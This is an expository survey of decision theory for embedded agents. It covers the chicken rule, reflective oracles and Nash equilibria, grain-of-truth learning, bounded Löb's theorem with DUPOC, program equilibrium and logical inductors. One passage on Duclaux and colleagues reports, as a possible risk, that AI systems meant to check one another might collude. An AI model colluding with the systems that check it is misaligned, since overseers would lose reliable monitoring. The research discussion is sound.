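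Chris Leong argues that the chicken rule does not exclude all spurious proofs either. He imagines an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. Brain scans might let us prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We can also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which we can derive any utility we like. Leong makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture. If we can prove from the scans and the predictor's design that it will predict 5, assuming that the agent chooses 10 again leads to a contradiction. He points out that the agent never directly proves what it will choose, only facts about things that go with the choice.

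This objection does not apply to an agent that uses an oracle to search all proofs in S. If S proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that it would picture 10 if it chose 10, then S also proves that it does not choose 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent choose 10, so a sound S cannot prove both facts. The objection does apply to an agent that checks only some proofs and might miss the one that combines the two facts. It also applies to an outside observer who has the brain scans as extra premises, because the agent's chicken rule responds only to proofs in S.

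Leong complains more broadly that the rule is a hack that prevents one kind of contradiction without defining what a counterfactual is. Fallenstein's example supports this, because the rule works as intended there and the answer about action 1 still seems wrong.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests separating the agent's estimate of what an action would lead to from what it can prove follows from the action. The Troll Bridge argument needs the step that if the agent proves crossing is bad, it can cross only for a bad reason. An agent with a separate estimate could expect 10 from crossing even if it had such a proof, and would cross because of that estimate. The troll would then have no reason to blow up the bridge, so Löb's theorem would not apply and no such proof would exist.

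Demski does not think the two can differ freely, because someone could offer bets that guarantee a loss to an agent whose estimates differ from what it expects given that it takes the action. So he wants them to agree in every situation that really occurs and to differ only in some hypothetical ones. He had not yet built a theory that does this.

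## 2015 to 2026: oracles that answer questions about their own users

The agents described so far learn about their world from what S proves about it, and this causes several of their failures. An agent would not need proofs if it could work out directly what its world will do. A halting oracle does not make this possible, because it only answers questions about programs that do not call it, and any world that contains the agent does call it. For the same reason, the agent cannot in general predict another agent with the same oracle.

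### AIXI and its equals

AIXI, the best-known idealised learning agent, has the same limitation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It begins with a probability for every computable environment, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. It revises these probabilities as it receives observations and rewards, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices, partly because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing further output, and no program can identify all of these.

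AIXI is therefore not computable, although all its hypotheses are, so none of them describes a world containing a second AIXI or the machine that AIXI runs on. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this limitation as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show that more computing power doesn't help two agents predict each other. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and predict each other correctly. Whatever they choose, one of them loses, but that player would have foreseen the other's choice and switched. So they can't both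 predict correctly. If they try to predict by running each other's code, neither ever finishes.

Classical game theory solves Matching Pennies by letting each player choose heads with probability 1/2. To do this, it treats the players as special objects that the game's description must list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the same solution for agents that are ordinary parts of a program, as in the universe programs of 2011.

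### What a reflective oracle answers

Their oracle O takes a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and returns 1 or 0. M may flip coins, and it may call O. If M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1, the answer must meet these conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) is 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) is 0.
- If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, O(M, p) may be either, and O may choose at random.

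An oracle that meets these conditions for every such M and p is reflective. A program can use it to find M's probability to any precision by querying it about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Separate calls are independent, so O may answer the same question differently if it randomises. In the 2011 model, by contrast, identical queries always receive identical answers.

The obvious way to attack such an oracle is to ask it for a prediction and then do the opposite:

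```
def M():
    return 1 - O(M, 1/2)
```

Let x be the probability that O answers 1. M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, M would return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so O would have to answer 1 every time, and x would be 1. If x were greater than 1/2, O would have to answer 0 every time, and x would be 0. So x must be 1/2. M then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third condition allows O to randomise.

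The same argument works for other values of p. Suppose a program asks O whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 9/10, then does the opposite of what O answers. If O answers 1 with probability 1/10, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 9/10. A similar program proves that no program can solve the halting problem, but this one does not rule out a reflective oracle. Any fixed answer from O would be wrong, but the conditions let O answer randomly when the probability equals p.

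### Why such an oracle exists

Programs can ask about one another in cycles and endless chains, so it is not obvious that one oracle can meet all the conditions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one does, using a fixed-point theorem:

1. Describe a candidate oracle by two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The other gives the probability that each program returns 1, and treats every state a program can reach during its run as a program too.
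2. Revise the list of answers. The new probability for (M, p) is 1 if the number listed for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
3. Revise the list of programs by following each program for one step. If the step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new number is the average of the numbers for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the program halts and returns 0 or 1, that is its number.
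4. Look for a pair of lists that is one of its own permitted revisions. Its list of answers describes a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted revisions also be permitted, and that permitted revisions remain so in the limit, so step 2 must allow every probability when the two numbers are equal. If it allowed only 0 or only 1, the answer for the program that does the opposite would jump between 0 and 1 at 1/2, and no value would be consistent.

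The conditions can also cover programs that may run forever. O must then answer 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, and the condition for answering 1 stays the same. If M never halts, any answer is acceptable. The later results about learning agents need this version.

### From one oracle call to a Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one call to the oracle. Suppose its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can return O(E, 1/2).

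For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is less than 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. (An agent with more actions can compare them in pairs and keep the better one each time.)

E gets the utilities by running the world with the agent's action replaced by 0 or 1. The world may contain other agents of the same type, whose programs refer back to this agent. This doesn't cause an infinite loop, because running an agent takes one oracle call, and the oracle always answers.

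In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability h and the second with probability g.

1. For the first player, heads wins with probability g and tails with probability 1 − g. Its program E therefore returns 1 with probability g.
2. For the second player, heads wins with probability 1 − h, so its E returns 1 with probability 1 − h.
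3. If g were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. The second player would then always choose tails, and g would be 0.
4. If g were less than 1/2, the first player would always choose tails, the second would always choose heads, and g would be 1.
5. So g is 1/2. The same reasoning shows that h is 1/2.

Neither player decides to randomise. Each does what the oracle answers, and the oracle has to randomise to be consistent.

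This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that the oracle's answers to the agents' queries meet the reflective conditions if and only if the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of their game. Every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle.

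Reflective oracles give an answer in games where the proof-searching agents of 2012 had none, such as the one in which two players each receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. There are three possible outcomes: player 0 chooses C and player 1 chooses D, they do the reverse, or both choose each option with probability 1/2 and receive 1/2 on average. Which one happens depends on which reflective oracle the agents have, not just on their programs.

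Fallenstein and colleagues also work in the other direction, using games to derive an oracle's answers. They consider a finite set of n queries about programs that call the oracle only on queries in the set, at most B times each. For any such set, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give reflective answers to all n queries. One player represents each query, and the probability that this player chooses 1 is the oracle's answer. The player has B copies, which provide independent samples of the answer. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies that forces it to use the same probability as the original. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore compute suitable answers for such a set.

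### Newcomb's problem and impossible actions

These agents follow causal decision theory, because each one changes only its own action when it compares outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, the universe program calls O(E, 1/2) twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. The agent considers replacing only the act, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. It therefore takes both and finds the second box empty. For the same reason, it defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

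A UDT agent has to consider changing both calls together. It could do this with a masked oracle, which gives the same answers as O except that its answer to the agent's own query is fixed in advance. E runs the whole world once with this answer fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compares the utilities. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the act change together, so the agent takes one box. It also cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

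But a masked oracle is usually not reflective, so changing one answer has no effect on other answers that should depend on it. If the opponent is an equivalent program with slightly different code, its choice comes from a different query. Masking leaves the answer to that query unchanged, so the agent defects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes if the predictor uses the query O(A, 1/2), about what the agent's program A will return, instead of repeating the agent's query O(E, 1/2). Nesov had pointed out this failure in 2010, for a method that replaced the visible calls to A and so missed a predictor with different code.

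For the change to spread, the agent would have to compare O with another reflective oracle that answers its query differently, and there may not be one. If a program always returns 1, every reflective oracle must answer 1 when asked whether the program returns 1 with probability above 1/2. Similarly, if E favours action 1 whatever the oracle answers, no reflective oracle makes the agent take action 0, so the agent has no consistent world in which to evaluate that action.

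A proof-searching agent faced the same difficulty when S proved that it would not take one of its available actions, and a probabilistic agent faced it when it had to condition on an action of probability 0. It is unclear how to adapt the chicken rule to an oracle that works with probabilities.

### How strong the oracle is

A halting oracle is enough to compute a reflective oracle, even though a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that a halting oracle cannot handle. The conditions on a reflective oracle do not guarantee that it can solve the halting problem.

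Leike and colleagues proved this using limit computability. A function is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the correct value, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can guess that M runs forever, run M, and change its guess if M halts.

The existence proof from 2015 did not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to one:

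1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At level k, assign an answer probability to each of the first k queries, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ. There are finitely many ways to do this.
3. Run the programs in these queries for k steps each, with the assigned answers. If the results already violate the reflective conditions, reject the assignment.
4. If the assignment passes, go on to level k + 1, where the earlier probabilities may change only by a small amount. If no assignment at that level passes, go back and try another one.

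A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded probabilities pass the test at every level, so the search can always continue. Each level has finitely many options, so the search returns to it only finitely many times. Every answer probability therefore converges, and the limits form a reflective oracle.

A program with a halting oracle can check whether a guess will ever change by more than a given amount. It can therefore compute any limit-computable function, including this reflective oracle, to any precision.

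To see why the reverse fails, suppose that some program could use any reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. Give it the limit-computable oracle O. A program could then calculate the probability that O answers 1 to a query, instead of asking O. We could write a program that calculates this probability to within 1/3 for the question "does this program return 1 with probability above 1/2?", and returns the opposite of O's likelier answer. Unlike the earlier program that does the opposite, this one never randomises, so O must answer the question with 0 or 1 for certain. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two, so the program always makes O's answer wrong, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective.

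Some reflective oracles are stronger than this. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the conditions do not restrict the answers about a program that never halts. We can choose these answers freely, even to encode the solution to the halting problem, and then build the rest of the oracle around them. Leike and colleagues' result is about what a program can rely on when it knows only that its oracle is reflective.

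A consistent-guessing oracle has the same guaranteed strength. It answers questions about ordinary programs that return 0 or 1 if they halt. It must give the program's output if the program halts, and may answer either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever. No ordinary program can do this, because someone could write another program that asks it what their new program will return and then returns the opposite.

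A reflective oracle can supply these guesses, since O(M, 1/2) is correct whenever M is an ordinary program that returns 0 or 1. Conversely, consistent guesses can guide the search for a reflective oracle. Suppose the search has two options, at least one of which can continue forever. We write a program that explores both and, as soon as one reaches a dead end, returns the other. If one option is a dead end, the program halts and the guess is correct. If neither is, the program never halts, and either guess works because both options can continue forever. With these guesses, the search never has to backtrack.

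Neither oracle could reliably replace the halting oracle in the 2011 agent. The agent can ask a guessing oracle whether S proves or refutes a statement, and the answer is correct if S does either. But a sound S neither proves nor refutes that the agent takes a given action, so the oracle may answer that S refutes the statement. The chicken rule would then make the agent take that action for no reason.

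### The grain of truth problem

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* do not have to learn about each other, because each one's E contains the code of the whole world. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with only beliefs about their opponents' strategies. The players repeat the same game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always choose what seems best. Kalai and Lehrer showed that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this probability a grain of truth.

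The condition is hard to meet, although it sounds weak. One class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains those that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so two players who use them can have a grain of truth. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, the best response is no longer in the class, as Leike and colleagues note.

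Adding the missing strategy does not fix this, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). If player 2 expands the set of strategies it considers possible to include player 1's best response, its beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. Player 1 must then include that new strategy in its own set, which may change player 1's best response again. The solution has to be a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, it took 22 years for anyone to find a rich class of this kind.

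Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. This includes every computable strategy, and two further facts make it large enough:

- **Beliefs about the class stay in the class.** A player that considers all these strategies has to deal with programs that never return an action. An ordinary program cannot identify them. The oracle gives definite answers about them anyway, which in effect assigns the missing probability to some action.
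- **Best responses stay in the class.** A program with the oracle can calculate the expected utility of each action as precisely as it likes. If two actions are exactly equal, it would compare ever better approximations forever. One call to the oracle settles the comparison, and in a tie either answer is acceptable.

Exact ties had also caused trouble for the 2011 agent when its utilities were real numbers. The reflective oracle guarantees that the agent takes some action, and never the worse one, but it doesn't detect ties.

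If O is limit computable, so are all the strategies in the class. An ordinary program can therefore approximate them, although nobody can say in general how long it must run to reach a given accuracy.

Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result followed immediately for Bayesian players who know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the same authors, supply the missing proof for known repeated games and find that the players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian. The players also don't need built-in randomness to reach an equilibrium such as the one in Matching Pennies.

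### Earlier impossibility proofs and a shared oracle

Several earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar showed that in games like Matching Pennies, no class can meet every condition on a list of reasonable ones. One condition is that for each randomising strategy, the class must contain a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the randomising strategy plays with at least a certain positive probability.

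The class built from a reflective oracle violates this condition. If all programs are numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round t for what program t would do, and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class has some number t, and in round t it picks an action that the first strategy never takes.

In a different argument, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random real number to every payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility, and the random numbers make this almost impossible. The players therefore choose deterministically, and either fail to predict each other or fail to take advantage of their predictions.

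Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only payoffs that a program can calculate, not arbitrary real ones. They add that the oracle influences the players' beliefs, because it determines how to treat programs that never halt. This gives it enough freedom to make the two utilities exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore depends on an oracle whose free choices are consistent for all the players at once.

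This works only if all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for real players, but they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Convergence can also fail if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each is nearly certain from the start that departing from its own pattern will bring zero reward forever. Neither ever tests this belief, so neither learns that it could do better, even though each has a grain of truth.

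A method called Thompson sampling avoids this by making the player explore. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within any given margin of the best response approaches 1. The result holds for every computable game, even if the players do not know at first that there are other players.

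### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions if the strategies it considers possible include its own. Wyeth and colleagues apply their construction to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them as it would predict another agent's and chooses only its present action by comparing expected rewards. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they gave no class of strategies for which this is true. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle are such a class. A shared oracle is easier to accept here because a single agent uses it to model both itself and its environment.

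Meulemans and colleagues remove the division between the agent and its environment. Their agent considers whole universes, each of which determines both what the agent observes and what it does. Its own actions are therefore evidence about the rest of the universe. If the agent has learned that another agent tends to act as it does, it expects the other to cooperate if it cooperates itself. It reasons as evidential decision theory recommends, and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

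The 2011 agent also cooperated with its copy, but only because S could prove from the source code that both would act alike. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues needs neither the source code nor a proof, and can take account of partial similarity. They argue that such an agent will expect some similarity from the start if it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, because one piece of code can describe what similar agents have in common, which shortens the description.

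Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions are connected with other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium, which the players in this model do not generally reach, instead takes the other players' strategies as fixed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if the agents have a grain of truth. To provide one, they construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes that contain agents using the same predictor. It is an alternative to reflective oracles.

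An agent that treats its actions as evidence has to condition on them, so actions of probability 0 could again be a problem. An agent that gives positive weight to every computable universe need not give any action probability 0, because some of these universes contain an agent that takes it. But its estimate for an action it hardly ever takes then depends on the universes in which it would take that action, and these may be strange in other ways. For example, Soares and Fallenstein's agent misjudged the best action because it expected to take that action only if damaged by cosmic rays.

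Learning does not necessarily correct such an estimate. Meulemans and colleagues rely on a convergence theorem which guarantees that the agent's predictions become accurate for the events its actual behaviour produces. It guarantees little about actions the agent has stopped taking. A subjective embedded equilibrium requires only that each player's choice is best by its own beliefs, so an agent that has settled on defecting may never find out that its copy would have cooperated.

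## 2016 to 2026: how much survives without an oracle

No computer can run an agent that consults a halting oracle or a reflective oracle. A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, or replace proofs with estimates that improve as it computes. The 2010 agents that limited proof length could take one box in Newcomb's problem. But many later results rely on Löb's theorem, whose ordinary form does not show that a proof is short enough for such a program to find.

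### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a simpler form. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as an agent's proof budget.

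**Theorem.** Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than any constant multiple of log k. Suppose S proves, for all k above some threshold, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true. Then S proves p[k] for all k above some second threshold.

Their main example is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with a length limit:

```
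def DUPOC_k(opponent):
    if S proves "opponent(DUPOC_k) = C" in at most k symbols:
        return C
    return D
```

Let p[k] be "DUPOC_k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC_k finds one and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, and two copies of DUPOC_k cooperate if k is large enough.

The two copies cooperate, although most people expect them to defect, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other has a proof that the first has a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof. The proof of cooperation avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, as in the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem. Let g(k) be a length that also grows faster than any multiple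 of log k, but is much smaller than f(k).

1. Let ψ[k] be the sentence "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]".
2. Suppose ψ[k] has such a proof. S can verify this and combine it with ψ[k] to prove p[k]. If g(k) is small enough, the proof of p[k] has at most f(k) symbols.
3. By assumption, p[k] is then true. Steps 1 and 2 have therefore proved ψ[k].
4. The argument is the same for every k except where it mentions k, and writing k takes about log k symbols. For large k, ψ[k] therefore has a proof shorter than g(k).
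5. So both ψ[k] and its "if" part are true, and p[k] follows.

How much larger f(k) must be depends on how much work step 2 takes, where S verifies that a proof is correct. Critch and colleagues assume that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) assume only that it grows polynomially. This is still enough for DUPOC, because every power of log k grows more slowly than k.

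DUPOC cooperates with copies of itself and also with a broad class of other programs that, roughly speaking, cooperate whenever they can easily verify that the other player will. One of these is CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", much like the moral arguments of the early UDT agents. A third program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. The same theorem shows that two copies of CUPOD with large budgets defect, even though its rule looks more generous than DUPOC's. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame" for such strange results.

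### Small budgets and slow searches

An agent with too small a budget takes its default action. CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Two copies of DUPOC defect against each other if their budget is small, although a slightly longer search might have let them cooperate.

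Nobody has calculated how large the budget must be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific agents in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. The theorem proves that cooperation is possible, and a bound with explicit constants would also give an estimate of the budget it requires.

Even a sufficient budget may be useless in practice, because checking every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, so two copies of DUPOC can test the known proof of their cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. Finding a proof to test first becomes harder as the two programs differ more, since the proof depends on the details of both. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with a heuristic search could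 cooperate on an ordinary computer.

A less obvious loss is the easy method for calculating what agents do. If DUPOC and CUPOD both have an oracle and no length limit, the tables of provability logic immediately show how they act against each other. In row 0 every search succeeds, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. In every later row both searches fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. But with limited budgets, Critch and colleagues could only conjecture this result. Proving it requires ruling out short proofs, while the bounded theorem establishes that certain short proofs exist. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because S can check every candidate and so prove that a statement has no proof of at most k symbols.

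Duclaux and colleagues settled this case with a transposition argument. Exchanging C and D turns the statement DUPOC tries to prove into the one CUPOD tries to prove, so if the proof system treats the two letters alike, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate because it had proved that CUPOD cooperates, yet CUPOD would defect. A sound system rules this out, so both searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, but for some results Lean verifies only that they follow from an unproved assumption about proof length. Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic is enough to establish bounded versions of all the agents that provability logic can handle.

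### Simulation in place of proof

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld has studied programs that run each other's code instead of proving things about it. He discussed this work in February 2026 in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, an interview about program equilibrium. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code.

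Two programs that simply simulate each other never finish. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has an average of 1/ε levels before one cooperates outright, and every level above copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this program with probability ε. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

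A later paper by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extends this method to more players and equilibria. Their programs can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's earlier equality-testing programs can sustain, but only if they share a source of randomness. Similarly, the players with reflective oracles needed to share one oracle.

Oesterheld says in the interview that researchers want equilibria to survive harmless changes, such as an extra space in the code, but usually don't define this robustness formally. Robust programs tend to respond to an opponent's behaviour more than to its text, and he notes that researchers define fair decision problems in a similar way. He doubts that dependence on behaviour alone is a sufficient definition.

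Duclaux and colleagues drop the assumption that players can read all of each other's code, and instead give each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. This gives the usual game between readable programs if the distribution is always certain and correct, and the original game if it never depends on the opponent. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and made cooperation more common in a model where successful strategies spread. The researchers see this as a possible risk, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude.

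### A chicken rule for an ordinary program

The LessWrong post *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) applies the chicken rule to a single agent without an oracle. Its program f considers the actions one at a time, and for each action s goes through the proofs in PA in order of length:

- If it finds a proof of "f≠s", it returns s at once.
- If it finds a proof of "f=s → u=r" for some fraction r, it records r and, after checking the remaining proofs of that length, moves on to the next action.

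After considering every action, it returns the one with the highest recorded utility. The post requires PA to prove some utility for every action, so f always finishes and needs no length limit.

Suppose the shortest proof of a utility for s has length n. If PA also had a proof of "f≠s" no longer than n, f would find it and return s. The whole computation, written out, would then be a PA proof of "f=s", so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, every proof of "f≠s" is longer than n. The 2011 agent's computation cannot be written out as a PA proof, so that agent needed more than consistency to rule out a proof that it does not take its second action.

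This prevents f from refuting an action and then deriving an arbitrary utility from the refutation. It does not exclude every spurious proof, according to the post itself. PA might have a proof of a wrong utility that is shorter than the natural proof but does not include "f≠s" as a step. The two proofs together would refute the action, but the refutation would be longer than any proof f checks. Nesov's 2012 finite rule handled this by searching to slightly more than twice the length of the natural proofs, so the designer had to know that length in advance.

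The post's author thought it "a bit 'cheating'" to give the programs an oracle for questions their formal system could not decide. Nesov replied that the post's idea already existed as the chicken rule, that the modal formulation doesn't need the rule, and that the results hold without an oracle if one uses a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

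A finite agent often has to act before it can prove what its actions lead to. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and others at MIRI, presents an algorithm for such cases. The algorithm assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language, including those about its own probabilities. Demski's policy-selection agent uses an algorithm of this kind.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the definition of a good assignment of probabilities, which is based on a comparison to a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the algorithm gives the statement a probability of 50% one day, traders can buy or sell shares for 50 cents that day. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits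 while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a simple pattern predicts which programs of a certain type return 1. If the prices didn't reflect this pattern, a trader could exploit it for repeated profit. So the inductor must learn the pattern, often long before it could run the programs.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the inductor values shares by considering every assignment of truth values that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" still allow. A statement that S never proves can therefore keep a positive probability, so the probabilities are more than estimates of what S will prove. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, even when S proves neither and a provability oracle would answer no to both.

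The oracle's answers are exact and immediate, but the inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run, so a particular estimate may be badly wrong when the agent has to act.

### The cost of exploration

Suppose an agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking it. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an inductor that makes this agent take $5 every time. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the payoff will be low if the agent takes $10. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take $10. The bet keeps the estimate for $10 low, so the agent takes $5, and the trader never loses money and can repeat the bet forever.

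With epsilon exploration, the agent sometimes takes each action regardless of its estimates. The trader then loses money, and the agent learns to take $10 in all but at most a fraction ε of cases. One way to explore is to take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, which is the chicken rule with probabilities in place of proofs. But the 2011 agent never has to act on its chicken rule if S is sound, whereas an exploring agent does take bad actions. If one of these is disastrous, even a small ε is too large for an agent that makes many decisions.

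Exploration can also teach the agent to choose badly. Suppose it receives the amount it takes, plus $100 times the probability its inductor assigns to it taking $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Exploring does not change that probability, so taking $10 always earns $5 more. The agent learns to take $10 almost every time and receives about $10, although it would receive nearly $105 if it reliably took $5. Similarly, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that imitates it learns that it scores higher when it defects unpredictably.

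A threshold rule has another problem if the predictor is perfect. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only when the agent will take just that box after seeing it full. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, its inductor would become nearly certain that it takes one box here. The probability of taking both would fall below the threshold, and the rule would make the agent take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, so the agent sees a full box only finitely many times.

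Benson-Tilsen proposed a different way to learn the effects of actions with logical inductors, but thought it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals too.

The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles* concerns information the agent learns by computing. Suppose the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not. The agent can take $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1. But the agent learns to take $10 in both cases, because it cannot receive the reward when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 its action does not affect what it would have done had the bit been 0.

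A UDT agent with ordinary probabilities would choose the policy that is best according to its prior, the probabilities it had before learning the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, so before learning the bit, an agent that uses one would prefer committing to a different rule over leaving the choice to its later self.

### Trusting a later self

An agent that acts only on proofs in S also has difficulty trusting a later self that does the same. It would have to prove in S that whatever S proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent S. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

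In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport use probabilities instead. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but had not shown that an agent would keep its decision procedure. The three sketch results showing that an agent using either version of UDT would keep it.

The version that chooses a complete policy has no reason to modify itself if payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes a self-modification is exactly as good as another that produces the same behaviour without one. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because a single calculation makes every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust its own later decisions.

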